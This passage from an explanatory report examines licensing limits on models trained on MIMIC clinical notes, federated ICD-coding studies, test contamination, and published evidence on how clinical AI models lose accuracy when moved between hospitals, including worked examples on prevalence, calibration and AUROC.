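The agreement restricts what users do with "the data", and bans sharing it, but doesn't mention trained models. Me-LLaMA memorised passages from MIMIC-III, and anyone who downloads a model like this could recover some of the text that the agreement protects. This makes it hard for a developer to defend the argument that such a model's weights aren't data and are therefore exempt from the ban on sharing.

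Under PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), developers should treat any model derived from MIMIC as containing sensitive information, and if they share it, they should do so on PhysioNet under the same agreement as the notes. MIMIC's own website has the same guideline. Some developers follow it; *Clinical sentiment analysis of ICU notes*, for example, says its MIMIC-trained model will be available only to credentialed users. Others published their models before the guideline existed. Emily Alsentzer and colleagues trained Bio_ClinicalBERT on MIMIC-III notes in 2019, and anyone can download it from the model-sharing website Hugging Face.

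The guideline uses the word "should" and isn't one of the agreement's ten clauses, so it is unclear whether a developer who posts a model elsewhere has broken the contract or only ignored advice. The meaning of "derived" is also unclear. A MIMIC-trained model that writes synthetic notes produces a derived dataset, and a second model trained on those notes might count as derived too, even though it was never trained on real ones. The guideline also doesn't distinguish between a classifier that returns only diagnosis codes and a model that writes text.

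Selling a model raises a further problem, because the agreement allows only scientific research. Companies can do research, as Lightning Rod Labs did, and publish what they learn, but training a commercial coding product on MIMIC is much harder to describe as research. A company might say it trained the model for a study and decided to sell it later. The agreement leaves unclear whether the research limit covers the finished weights.

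If the same terms apply to the weights, they would limit the users as well as the seller. The hospital that wants its discharge summaries coded could download a MIMIC-trained model from PhysioNet and study how well it works, but it couldn't use the model to prepare its bills, because billing isn't scientific research. A hospital or company that plans to use such a model in practice should get written permission from PhysioNet first.

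Dataset owners can write clearer terms. The licence for AI-READI (2025), an American diabetes dataset, expressly allows commercial as well as research use, but sets strict conditions on security and on passing the data to others. AI-READI isn't a collection of clinical notes, so it can't replace MIMIC, but its licence could be a model for a future release of notes.

### A French coding study that used notes from Boston

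In 2019, a French team that included Binbin Xu and Gérard Dray trained a version of GPT-2 from scratch on more than 300,000 emergency notes from one French hospital. This training greatly reduced the number of labelled notes the model needed to classify injuries. The team wanted to extend the work to other hospitals and a wider range of diagnosis codes, but legal barriers to sharing data prevented this. Xu and Dray write in *Federated Learning for ICD Classification with Lightweight Models and Pretrained Embeddings* that access to data, not model capacity, had become the main obstacle.

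A 2025 study used MIMIC-IV as a proxy for the records of many hospitals. It kept 121,344 discharge summaries with ICD-10 codes and 207,817 with the older ICD-9 codes, and divided the training notes at random among 20 simulated hospitals. An existing language model converted each note into a list of 768 to 1,536 numbers. The simulated hospitals then used federated averaging to train a small classifier that predicted the ICD codes from those numbers.

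Federated training worked about as well as training on all the notes together. The best micro-F1 for ICD-10 was 0.399 with federated training and 0.396 with pooled training. For ICD-9, the best scores were 0.424 with federated training and 0.433 with pooled training. Some weaker combinations lost much more, including one that fell from 0.378 to 0.291. The choice of language model mattered more than the design of the classifier.

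These results show that the software works and that dividing a large, uniform collection of notes into 20 parts need not reduce accuracy much. Any credentialed researcher can check them by repeating the experiment on the same notes. A French hospital planning a federated project could use the results to choose a language model and estimate the computing power it would need.

The study can't show how well the method would work across 20 real hospitals. The random division gives all 20 simulated hospitals the same templates, abbreviations, doctors and mix of patients, although Xu and Dray describe it as a way to simulate the varied nature of hospitals. MIMIC-IV has more than two discharge summaries per patient on average, so a random split could also put one patient's notes in several of these hospitals. Xu and Dray acknowledge that the close match occurred under "idealized conditions".

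Using MIMIC as a proxy also changed the task, because it replaced the original project's French emergency notes with English discharge summaries and American codes. To give each simulated hospital at least 10 examples of every code, Xu and Dray dropped all codes with fewer than 200 notes. This left 1,085 ICD-10 codes, about 1.5% of the American catalogue, and removed the rare codes for which hospitals would benefit most from combining their data. The legal barriers that had stopped the first project were still in place when the second ended.

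### How often researchers rely on substitutes

In *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025) reviewed 30 studies published between 2019 and mid-2024. Half used MIMIC, and only two tested a model on a dataset other than the one used to develop it. *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine* reviewed 22 studies, 10 of which used MIMIC.

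Both reviews cover topics that suit MIMIC, which has plenty of radiology reports and intensive-care records. Cancer research relies less on shared data. Of the 226 studies reviewed in *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* (Kayira and colleagues, 2026), only 28 used a public collection of notes or released their own. Most of the others used one institution's records, and none combined notes from different countries. Researchers mentioned restricted access to notes more often than any other problem. Cancer researchers therefore don't depend on data from Boston's intensive-care patients, but other researchers can rarely check their results.

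Research on diagnosis coding has a similar weakness. *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding* (Tangudomkit, Chairat and Chaichulee, 2026) reviewed 24 studies published from 2020 to 2025, including the French one. It gave 17 of them the lowest grade for generalisability, which was for studies that were limited or used a single site. It also found that 87.5% of the studies had not gone beyond the research stage.

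In the largest review, *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) used language models to help sort 4,609 studies from January 2022 to September 2025, covering all of clinical medicine. Only 1,048 of the studies (23%) used real patient data, while 1,857 used simulated scenarios and 1,704 used examination-style tasks. A study on MIMIC is therefore among the more realistic ones, because its data come from real patients.

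MIMIC is also used to train models for languages other than English. *The word and the way* describes a German medical language model whose training corpus includes 330,485 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV. A German hospital that uses this model relies partly on patient records from Boston, even if it has never applied for access to them.

### Why shared data are still useful

The best argument for a shared dataset is that other researchers can find mistakes in studies that use it. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* found that many MIMIC studies predict an outcome, such as death in hospital, using diagnosis codes from the same stay, which can greatly inflate accuracy. Coders normally assign those codes after the patient has left or died, so a doctor treating the patient wouldn't have them.

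MIMIC's convenience let many teams repeat the same error, which could count against the dataset, but the error isn't specific to MIMIC. Researchers could demonstrate it because they had the same records as the teams that made it. Nobody outside a hospital can run that check on a study of its private records. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* gives no evidence on how often private datasets have the problem.

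Shared notes also make it possible to compare models fairly. If one team reports an F1 of 0.60 on its own hospital's notes and another reports 0.55 on a different hospital's, the second hospital's notes may be harder to code. When both teams use the same MIMIC summaries, codes, and training and test split, the difference is more likely to come from the models. Students with no connection to a hospital can lawfully do this research. Hospitals can also use MIMIC to rule out poor methods before risking their own patients' privacy.

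A shared test becomes less useful as more people develop models on it. Teams keep the methods that score well, so the methods in use gradually come to suit one hospital's notes. A high score on MIMIC is a reason for a hospital choosing a coding model to try it on its own summaries, but it doesn't replace that trial.

### Whether general models have already seen the test

A test is contaminated if its questions or answers were in the model's training data. Suppose a model would normally get 60% of cases right, but has memorised the answers to one case in ten. If it gets all of those right and 60% of the rest, it scores 64%, and the extra four points won't carry over to new patients.

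Examination questions and published case reports are very likely to be in a model's training data already, because both are on the open web. The Pile, a large public collection of training text, includes articles from PubMed Central, the archive from which PMC-Patients takes its cases. A model may therefore give the correct diagnosis for a published case because the report was in its training data. Asclepius's notes are rewritten from those cases, so they could have the same problem when researchers use them as a test.

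MIMIC is less exposed because its notes aren't supposed to be online. They could still get into training data if a researcher posts them by mistake or uses a service that keeps its users' text. They could also get in through derived material, such as synthetic notes written by models trained on MIMIC. *Revisiting the MIMIC-IV Benchmark* (2025) proposed adding a benchmark built from MIMIC-IV to Hugging Face's dataset library. More tools and copies create more chances for a leak, though adding the benchmark wouldn't in itself publish any patient's record.

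There is little direct evidence of how much MIMIC text general models were trained on. The memorisation tests by Li, Qian and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 had memorised almost nothing from MIMIC-III, but Llama 2 is an old model, and companies rarely publish full lists of their current training data. Tests for verbatim recall would also miss a model that had learned from paraphrased notes.

MIMIC stores its official diagnosis codes in separate tables, so a model trained only on the discharge summaries wouldn't have seen which codes the hospital assigned. Contamination would probably inflate scores more on tasks whose answer is in the note itself, such as predicting the next sentence or writing the summary's final section.

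Researchers can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on MIMIC with its scores on notes that no outsider could have seen. A drop on the private notes doesn't prove contamination, because those notes may come from a hospital with different patients and practices. A cleaner test would use new notes from Beth Israel, written after the model's training ended and not yet released, but only people with access to that hospital's records can run it.

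## Why accuracy falls at a new hospital

A model trained on MIMIC often does worse at another hospital because the two hospitals differ, even if contamination didn't inflate its MIMIC score. The hospital whose data trained the model is the source site, and the hospital that tests or uses it is the target site. Transfer loss is how much worse a model trained at the source site scores on the target site's test data than a model trained at the target site. Comparing one model's scores at the two sites doesn't measure transfer loss, because one hospital's patients may be harder for any model to make predictions about.

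The causes of a model's drop in accuracy at a new hospital are easiest to separate in coded records. A researcher can compare albumin results from two hospitals and check whether the values, the missing entries or the relation to death differ. Clinical notes are subject to the same kinds of change but are much harder to compare.

### Three kinds of change

Let $x$ be the contents of a record and $y$ the answer the model should give, such as a diagnosis code or whether the patient died.

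The distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, differs between hospitals that treat different patients or record different data about them. In intensive care, staff measure blood gases and blood pressure around the clock. Most patients on a general ward are less ill and have far fewer measurements. A high lactate level may imply the same risk in both places, but a model trained on very few mildly ill patients has little basis for its predictions about them.

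The frequency of outcomes, $P(y)$, changes when a condition is more common at one hospital than at the other. A specialist heart hospital assigns the heart failure code to a much larger share of its discharge summaries than a general hospital does.

The third change is in $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label given the record. Suppose a summary mentions long-standing high blood pressure that nobody treated during the stay. Coders at one hospital add the code for it, while those at another leave it out. A model can't match both hospitals' codes from the summary alone, because the text is identical. A similar problem arises when two datasets define a disease differently. In *CardioMeta* (2026), a model trained on NHANES, an American health survey with standardised measurements, did much worse on MIMIC-IV, where the diagnoses came from hospital documentation. The MIMIC patients were also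 older and sicker, so $P(x)$ had changed too.

These changes are connected by Bayes' rule:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}$$

If a disease is rarer at the new hospital but causes the same symptoms, a patient with those symptoms is less likely to have it. The hospital can correct for this with arithmetic if it knows how common the disease is among its own patients, but it needs examples of its own coding to correct for different coding habits.

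### The same model at two levels of prevalence

Suppose a model has a sensitivity (another name for recall) of 0.80 for some condition. Its specificity is 0.90, so it correctly leaves 90% of patients without the condition unflagged. The model moves from a hospital where 20% of patients have the condition to one where 5% do, and both figures stay the same. These are the results for 1,000 patients at each hospital:

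| | 20% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 50 |
| Correctly flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Patients without the condition | 800 | 950 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Precision | 160/240 = 67% | 40/135 = 30% |

The share of flags that are correct falls from two in three at the first hospital to less than one in three at the second, although the model flags each kind of patient at the same rate as before. F1 falls from 0.73 to 0.43. A coding model's F1 can therefore drop at a new hospital just because a code is rarer there.

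AUROC doesn't change in this example because it depends on how the scores are distributed within each group, not on how many patients are in each.

Calibration does change. A model is well calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 30% risk, about 30% have the outcome. If only prevalence has changed, the hospital can correct each predicted probability $p$ by adjusting its odds:

$$\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \frac{p_s}{1-p_s} \times \frac{\pi_t/(1-\pi_t)}{\pi_s/(1-\pi_s)}$$

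Here $\pi$ is the prevalence, and $s$ and $t$ mark the source and target sites. If prevalence is 20% at the source and 5% at the target, the correction multiplies the odds by 0.21, so a predicted risk of 50% should become about 17%. The correction doesn't change the ranking of patients, so AUROC stays the same.

In a logistic regression, the same correction subtracts 1.56 from the intercept, the constant at the start of the equation. Researchers testing a model at a new hospital often skip this step to see how the original performs. *Prognostic value of 48-h reassessment of a laboratory-derived frailty index* fitted an equation for the 28-day outcome of sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV, with an intercept of −5.01, and applied it unchanged to patients at another hospital. That intercept partly reflects how often the outcome occurred in Boston, where the MIMIC-IV data were collected.

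A model that predicts outcomes after digestive procedures in patients with gastrointestinal cancer was poorly calibrated when researchers tested it on MIMIC-IV, according to *Perioperative nutrition-related laboratory profiles predict outcomes after digestive procedures*. Its AUROC for death in hospital was 0.724, but it predicted about 619 deaths and only 349 (56%) occurred. Within a year, 1.79 times as many patients died as it predicted. Recalibrating the one-year predictions reduced their mean squared error from 0.277 to 0.227 but barely improved how well they ranked patients by risk.

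### When AUROC changes too

In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024), van Amsterdam argues that how a new mix of patients changes a model's performance depends on whether the model predicts a cause or an effect.

A diagnostic model infers a disease from its effects, such as symptoms and test results. If the disease is more common among a new hospital's patients but each case looks the same, AUROC stays constant and calibration fails, as in the prevalence example. In one of van Amsterdam's simulations, a test result is on average one standard deviation higher in people with the disease, and AUROC is about 0.76 whether the disease affects 20%, 33% or 50% of patients.

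A prognostic model predicts a later outcome from a patient's present condition, so a new mix of patients changes $P(x)$ but not the risk for any given patient. A well-calibrated model stays calibrated, but its AUROC can change a lot. Suppose a model gives every patient the correct risk. On a ward where half the patients have a 1% risk of death and half have a 40% risk, its AUROC is 0.80. In an intensive-care unit where half have a 20% risk and half have a 30% risk, its AUROC is 0.57, because the patients' risks are so similar. A lower AUROC therefore doesn't prove that a model is wrong about the new patients.

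Van Amsterdam checked this against 1,170 external tests of 342 cardiovascular models. As expected, AUROC varied more between sites for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. The support is limited because only 16 of the tests involved diagnostic models.

In this framework, an official billing code, unlike a diagnosis, is an effect of the chart's text, because a coder assigns it after reading the chart. If two hospitals follow the same coding rules, a different mix of patients should mainly affect a coding model's AUROC. Poor calibration at the new hospital would suggest that coding habits differ, or that the model was poorly calibrated to begin with.

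Stable accuracy can also mean that the test wasn't demanding. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* reports on models trained on MIMIC-IV's earlier years and tested on its most recent ones. The outcome rose from 4.4% to 6.0% of cases, but each model's AUROC changed by at most 0.004. This suggests that accuracy can remain stable over time at one hospital, but that hospital's equipment, record system and coding department may have changed little.

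### Measurements with a different meaning

In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested how well models transfer between intensive-care patients in Boston and Dresden, in both directions. They used 94,458 records from MIMIC-IV, the Boston dataset, and 25,062 from Dresden's university hospital. They chose 28 routine items, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results. To help the models transfer, they left out treatments and reasons for admission, which depend more on the hospital.

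The researchers trained six kinds of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, to predict death in intensive care, a stay of at least seven days, and readmission within 72 hours. The table shows how far the models' AUROC fell at the other hospital, in points of 0.01. Each range runs from the smallest drop among the models to the largest.

| Prediction | Boston models in Dresden | Dresden models in Boston |
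|---|---|---|
| Death | 6.1–10.2 | 6.5–11.5 |
| Long stay | 15.0–20.1 | 0.8–8.9 |
| Readmission | 4.3–9.2 | 1.2–9.6 |

The table shows how far each model's score fell from its score at the hospital where it was trained. Transfer loss is the gap between that model's score at the new hospital and the score of a model trained there, which can be calculated from the published scores for one case. Boosted decision trees trained in Boston predicted long stays with an AUROC of 0.784 there and about 0.583 in Dresden. The best model trained in Dresden scored 0.737 there, so the transfer loss was about 15 points, compared with the 20-point drop in the table.

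Long stays were harder to predict in Dresden, even for local models, so Boston models were tested on a harder task in Dresden and Dresden models on an easier one in Boston. This explains some of the difference between the two directions. Bohlen and colleagues suggest that the hospitals also decide differently when a patient can leave. Discharge depends on hospital policy and clinical judgement as well as the patient's condition.

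The paper describes readmission as the prediction that transferred most consistently, but the models' accuracy was low to begin with, so it could not fall far. The boosted trees scored 0.646 in Boston and about 0.554 in Dresden, not far above guessing.

Bohlen and colleagues then compared the patterns that the models had learned at each hospital. Some were almost the same. At both, the risk of death was lowest at a heart rate of 70 to 80 beats per minute and a carbon dioxide pressure of about 40 mmHg. But a lower percentage of inspired oxygen meant a higher risk of death in models trained on MIMIC and a lower risk in models trained in Dresden. The likely reason is that Dresden records 21%, the concentration in ordinary air, for patients who aren't on a ventilator. The average recorded percentage was 31% in Dresden and 55% in MIMIC.

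Albumin, a blood protein, is a more worrying case because its values looked similar at the two hospitals. Models trained on MIMIC associated high albumin with survival, which agrees with the medical literature, while models trained in Dresden associated it with death. Bohlen and colleagues suspect that some other difference between the datasets distorts the relationship. One possible difference is which patients get tested, since the result was missing for 73% of MIMIC patients and 29% of Dresden patients.

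A hospital can't rule out a loss of accuracy by checking that its measurements fall within the range of the training data. The ranges in Boston and Dresden overlapped by more than 90%, but the models still lost accuracy. The hospital would also have to check how each measurement relates to the outcome among its own patients, which requires records with known outcomes.

The most flexible models lost the most accuracy, although they had been among the most accurate at the hospital where they were trained. The reversed relations for oxygen and albumin don't fully explain this, because simple and complex models both learned them. Bohlen and colleagues think the complex models also learned subtler patterns specific to that hospital. Language models are far more flexible than any model in this comparison, but they also train on much more data, so the result may not apply to them.

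Sometimes a model's forecasts can't be tested at a new hospital because the data are recorded differently there. *ICare-DT* (2026) describes a forecasting model trained on eICU and applied to 14,211 stays in MIMIC-IV. The researchers couldn't score its oxygen saturation forecasts because the corresponding field in MIMIC-IV contains only occasional blood-gas results.

### Outcomes that depend on the hospital

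The University of Chicago group behind the federated study of event models had earlier tested a MIMIC-trained model at its own hospital. In *Foundation models for electronic health records*, Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025) trained a similar next-event model, with a billion parameters, on MIMIC-IV's coded records. They fine-tuned it on MIMIC for each of four outcomes, then tested it on the first 24 hours of 53,991 stays in Chicago. For two of these outcomes, they excluded patients who had already been in intensive care or on a ventilator during those 24 hours.

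| Outcome | AUROC in MIMIC | AUROC in Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.910 | 0.914 |
| Stay of more than seven days | 0.789 | 0.750 |
| Later transfer to intensive care | 0.795 | 0.615 |
| Later use of a ventilator | 0.867 | 0.675 |

Differences in prevalence don't explain the falls in accuracy. After the exclusions, nearly 5% of patients at each hospital later went to intensive care, and just under 3% went on a ventilator.

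Unfamiliar inputs don't seem to be the main problem either, although the inputs had changed a great deal. Chicago's patients were younger, and 65% of them were African American, compared with 17% in MIMIC. The average Chicago record for the first day was about four times as long as MIMIC's. Software for detecting unusual records flagged 48% of the Chicago stays, compared with 9% of MIMIC's own test stays. But the model predicted intensive-care transfers slightly better for the flagged Chicago patients (0.623) than for the others (0.606).

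The most likely cause is a change in $P(y \mid x)$. Burkhart and colleagues point out that transfers and ventilation depend on free beds, hospital policy and triage rules, which the record may not show. Patients with identical measurements could go to intensive care at one hospital and stay on the ward at another. Death depends less on these decisions, and hospitals record it reliably.

Record length may also have been a different indicator of illness in Chicago. Flagged records were about equally long at both hospitals, but 87% of these patients in MIMIC had been in intensive care during the first day, compared with 20% in Chicago. A model trained on MIMIC could therefore have learned to treat a long record as a sign of severe illness, which would cause errors in Chicago.

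The test can't separate the effect of changing hospitals from the effect of the pandemic, because MIMIC's records ended in 2019 and the Chicago test patients were first admitted from May 2020 onwards. It also doesn't measure transfer loss, because the researchers didn't train a separate model on Chicago's records alone. Further training on a small share of the Chicago hospital's records recovered most of the lost accuracy, so its transfers weren't simply unpredictable.

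### How much each hospital records

A hospital might expect to avoid these problems by training part of a model on its own patients. Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records*, using a model pretrained on Stanford's coded records. They kept the model's weights fixed and used it to convert records from Columbia University's medical centre in New York into numerical summaries. They then trained a simple classifier on those summaries for each of 14 tasks, including predicting death, readmission and new diagnoses of diabetes or pancreatic cancer.

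The imported model did consistently worse than a model of the same design pretrained at Columbia. It also did worse than conventional models that Columbia had trained separately for each task, using features such as counts of past events. The final classifiers could learn from as many as 100,000 Columbia examples, so a lack of local labels doesn't fully explain the lower accuracy. The imported model's summaries probably left out information that the classifiers needed.

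Jeanselme and colleagues point to differences in the patients and in how their data are recorded. Columbia's patients averaged 118.4 days a year with at least one recorded event, compared with 28.6 for Stanford's. Few people need care on 118 days a year, so the Columbia figure may partly reflect short periods of observation, which inflate yearly rates. The Stanford figure also comes from a public subset of 6,739 patients, not from everyone whose records trained the model.

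The Stanford patients had about 1,718 individual laboratory results a year and Columbia's had 817, so Stanford's results were concentrated on far fewer days. The model reads events in order, with no explicit information about the time between them. A hundred consecutive entries might therefore cover a day or two at one hospital and several weeks at the other, and the model would have no direct way to detect the difference.

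This result comes from one model and one pair of hospitals. Jeanselme and colleagues also wanted to test a second Stanford model, MOTOR, which had performed best when they trained it locally. They couldn't, because they lacked information about the units of the laboratory results in its original training data. Without such documentation, even a model that is free to download can be impossible to use correctly.

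### Codes the model has never seen

Many models for coded records have a fixed vocabulary, with one entry for each kind of event. If another hospital uses a different code for the same blood test, the model has no entry for it and the software drops the event. Staff can translate one set of codes into another, but this takes a lot of work and introduces errors.

*PORTER* (Guo, Vettese and colleagues, 2026) replaced the codes with short descriptions. An existing biomedical language model converts a description such as "Measurement: potassium" into a list of numbers, so that different names for the same test should produce similar lists. A separate part of PORTER rescales each test result so that the lower limit of the hospital's normal range becomes 0 and the upper limit becomes 1. If the normal range for potassium is 3.5 to 5.0, a result of 5.5 becomes 1.33. A third part learns how events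 follow one another.

PORTER is a model trained on the records of 2.1 million patients at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. In the first test, the patients and outcomes stayed the same and only the names of the events changed, from a standard vocabulary to the hospital's own. Only two complete descriptions appeared in both vocabularies. PORTER's mean AUROC over 74 tasks was 0.848, compared with 0.873 for a model trained on the hospital's own names.

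Guo and colleagues describe this as recovering 97.1% of the performance. That overstates the recovery, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5. Measured from 0.5, PORTER recovered about 93%. The result is still good, since a fixed-vocabulary model couldn't have read the renamed records without translation or retraining.

The second test moved the model from children in Toronto to adults in MIMIC. The researchers had translated both hospitals' records into the same standard vocabulary, so the fixed-vocabulary model could process some of them. They trained every system's final classifiers on MIMIC patients.

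| Model | Mean AUROC on 36 MIMIC tasks |
|---|---|
| Trained in Toronto, fixed vocabulary | 0.810 |
| Trained in Toronto, PORTER | 0.823 |
| Trained on MIMIC, fixed vocabulary | 0.848 |

The fixed-vocabulary model lost 69% of MIMIC's events because its vocabulary had no entries for them. PORTER used all the events and reduced the transfer loss by about a third, from 0.038 to 0.025. That is a small gain for so much recovered data, perhaps because the 31% of events that the fixed-vocabulary model kept included many of the most informative ones.

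The gain depended on the meaning of the descriptions. Replacing each description's numbers with random ones lowered the mean AUROC on MIMIC to 0.812, almost the same as the fixed-vocabulary model's. Writing result values into the descriptions as text, instead of placing them within the normal range, lowered the score more, to 0.801.

The remaining loss of accuracy presumably comes from differences in patients and care, which descriptions can't remove. PORTER would recognise albumin in both Boston and Dresden, but it couldn't infer from that alone that high albumin goes with survival in one dataset and death in the other.

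*Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) reports a similar loss between countries. A model pretrained on NHIRD, Taiwan's national health insurance database, and then trained on MIMIC-IV for each task predicted death with an AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.924 after pretraining on MIMIC-IV. For long stays, the scores were 0.833 and 0.855. Without pretraining, the scores were 0.888 for death and 0.785 for long stays, so the Taiwanese records were a useful substitute for much of the local data.

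### Which tests start from public data

A hospital that adopts a model trained on MIMIC, a public dataset, applies it to private data. Many published tests transfer models in another direction or train part of the model at the target site.

| Test | Direction | Training at the target site |
|---|---|---|
| Bohlen and colleagues, Boston to Dresden | Public to private | None |
| Burkhart and colleagues, MIMIC to Chicago | Public to private | None in the scores above |
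| Bohlen and colleagues, Dresden to Boston | Private to public | None |
| Guo and colleagues, Toronto to MIMIC | Private to public | Final classifiers |
| *Bridging the EHR Divide*, Taiwan to MIMIC | Private to public | Training for each task |
| Jeanselme and colleagues, Stanford to Columbia | Private to private | Final classifiers |
| *ICare-DT*, eICU to MIMIC | Public to public | None |
| *CardioMeta*, NHANES to MIMIC | Public to public | None in the direct test |

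The loss of accuracy between two hospitals depends on which one supplied the training data, as the predictions of long stays in Boston and Dresden showed. The small losses from Toronto and Taiwan to MIMIC therefore don't establish that a MIMIC-trained model would lose equally little in Toronto or Taiwan. Both tests also used MIMIC patients to train the final stage, and a hospital without labelled records couldn't do the same with its own patients.

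Tests between public datasets are the easiest to run because they don't need a private hospital's cooperation. For example, *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts deaths in neurological intensive care. Researchers trained it on MIMIC-IV and tested it on eICU without refitting. This tests transfer, but only between American intensive-care units.

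*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of research on sepsis in intensive care, found that fewer than half of the studies tested their models on outside data. It also warns that repeated use of MIMIC and eICU makes the studies less independent than they appear. Good results from ten models on the same Boston patients in MIMIC are much weaker evidence about performance at a new hospital than good results from one model at ten hospitals.

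## Measured transfer on clinical text

How much accuracy a model for clinical notes loses at a new hospital depends heavily on its task. In published tests, models that look for a diagnosis the doctor has written down lost little, while models that find identifiers or assign injury codes lost much more. Most of these tests compare one model's scores at two sites, so they measure a drop in score, which can differ a lot from the transfer loss.

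### Identifiers in another hospital's notes

*SHIELD* (Posada, Datta and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study by Xi Yang and colleagues in which a de-identification model's F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.86 when it moved between institutions. If its precision and recall were equal, the model went from missing 4% of identifiers to missing 14%. In notes with 53 identifiers each, like the cancer notes from Texas, the number missed per note would rise from about two to about seven. *SHIELD* also cites two studies from 2025 as evidence that transfer "remains fragile". One compared public notes with private ones from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, and the other took place at a British hospital.

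Their own experiment shows which identifiers cause the problem. SHIELD contains 1,381 Stanford notes, chosen to cover a wide range of patients and document types. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the identifiers in about 13,000 other Stanford notes, and the researchers used those labels to train DeBERTa v3, a model with 184 million weights that runs on an ordinary workstation. They tested it on SHIELD and, without further training, on the 1,304 notes of i2b2-2014.

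The table gives recall in two ways. The first counts an identifier as found if the model marked at least 80% of its characters. The second counts each token separately.

| Identifier | Whole identifiers, Stanford | Whole identifiers, i2b2 | Tokens, Stanford | Tokens, i2b2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Doctors' names | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Patients' names | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
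| Record and other ID numbers | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Telephone numbers | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Hospital names | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| Other locations | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.83 |

Posada and colleagues conclude that detection of dates, ID numbers and telephone numbers transfers reliably, while detection of hospital names and other locations doesn't. The i2b2 results support this for dates but not for telephone numbers, where recall fell by 29 points. The evidence for telephone numbers comes from a third collection, 46,313 radiology reports compiled by another Stanford group, in which the model found 99% of the telephone numbers. Radiology reports follow predictable templates, which may have used formats that also appeared in the training notes.

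Hospital names can transfer better than the table suggests. An older model trained only on the radiology reports found 87% of the hospital names in i2b2, more than twice as many as the SHIELD model, with slightly higher precision. The SHIELD model's low recall of 0.39 may therefore be due more to how the Stanford labels defined a hospital name than to hospital names in general. Its recall of 0.02 for hospital names in the radiology reports means little, because that collection's "hospital" category contained vendor names after conversion to common labels.

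Part of the apparent loss arises because the datasets mark the start and end of identifiers differently. The i2b2 annotators labelled street, city, state and postcode separately, whereas locations in the Stanford notes average about nine tokens, long enough for a whole address. A model that marks an address as one piece may get credit for only one of its parts. Recall for locations fell by only four points when counted by token.

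The token columns are also the better guide to privacy because they measure how much identifying text the model missed. The worst result was for ID numbers, where the share of missed tokens rose from 7% to 28%. This category includes medical record numbers, which identify a patient far more directly than a hospital's name does. For patients' names, the share rose from 10% to 18%. The model may have labelled some of the missed tokens as another kind of identifier, and the software would still remove those.

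Nobody in this experiment trained the same model on i2b2 notes, so it is unclear how much of the fall is transfer loss and how much, if any, is due to the i2b2 notes being harder.

### Diagnoses written in the note

A hospital can use software to identify its heart-failure patients by searching their notes for the diagnosis. Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, tested this at Massachusetts General Hospital and Beth Israel Deaconess, both in Boston. People read 1,400 notes from each hospital and recorded whether the note's author affirmed that the patient had heart failure. The best model was a logistic regression that used counts of relevant phrases, diagnosis codes and drugs.

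The model had an AUROC of 0.968 when trained at Beth Israel and tested at Massachusetts General, and 0.927 when trained at Massachusetts General and tested at Beth Israel. The closest available substitute for a model trained at the target hospital is one trained and tested on notes from both hospitals, which scored 0.968. Compared with that score, the transfer loss was about 0.04 at Beth Israel and zero at Massachusetts General.

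The first direction is more useful to anyone considering a MIMIC-trained model, because MIMIC's data comes from Beth Israel. The notes weren't from MIMIC, and many were from later years, but the result suggests that the way Beth Israel's doctors record heart failure is easy to recognise elsewhere in the city.

The task was easy to transfer, though. The two phrases that counted most towards a diagnosis were "CHF" and "congestive heart failure", which doctors at both hospitals use. The phrase that counted most against one was "CHF father", from notes on family history. The researchers had also selected notes that contained heart-related keywords, which favours a model that counts keywords. That model easily beat a RoBERTa-based model, which scored 0.866. But the researchers hadn't trained RoBERTa, a general language model, on any clinical notes, so this is a poor test of what a language model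 could do.

Both hospitals are also large academic centres. *Quantification of BERT Diagnosis Generalizability Across Medical Specialties Using Semantic Dataset Distance* (2020) cites an earlier model of intensive-care prognosis that did better at another academic centre than at a local community hospital. Small differences in wording can also make a simple program fail. In the paper's example, NegEx, which looks for negated findings, misses "afebrile" (without fever), a word some hospitals use more than others.

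*Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (2021) took models trained to predict diagnosis codes on MIMIC-III and tested them on 1,118 i2b2 notes without further training. The AUROC was comparable to the score on MIMIC-III, although the two sets of notes differ in structure and style. The researchers concluded that their models can generalise to other hospitals.

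The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. The test covered only five codes, while a hospital's coders choose from tens of thousands, and its notes were collected for a competition on heart-disease risk factors. It also tested transfer over little geographic distance, since i2b2's notes come mostly from Boston hospitals. A stable AUROC also doesn't rule out a fall in precision.

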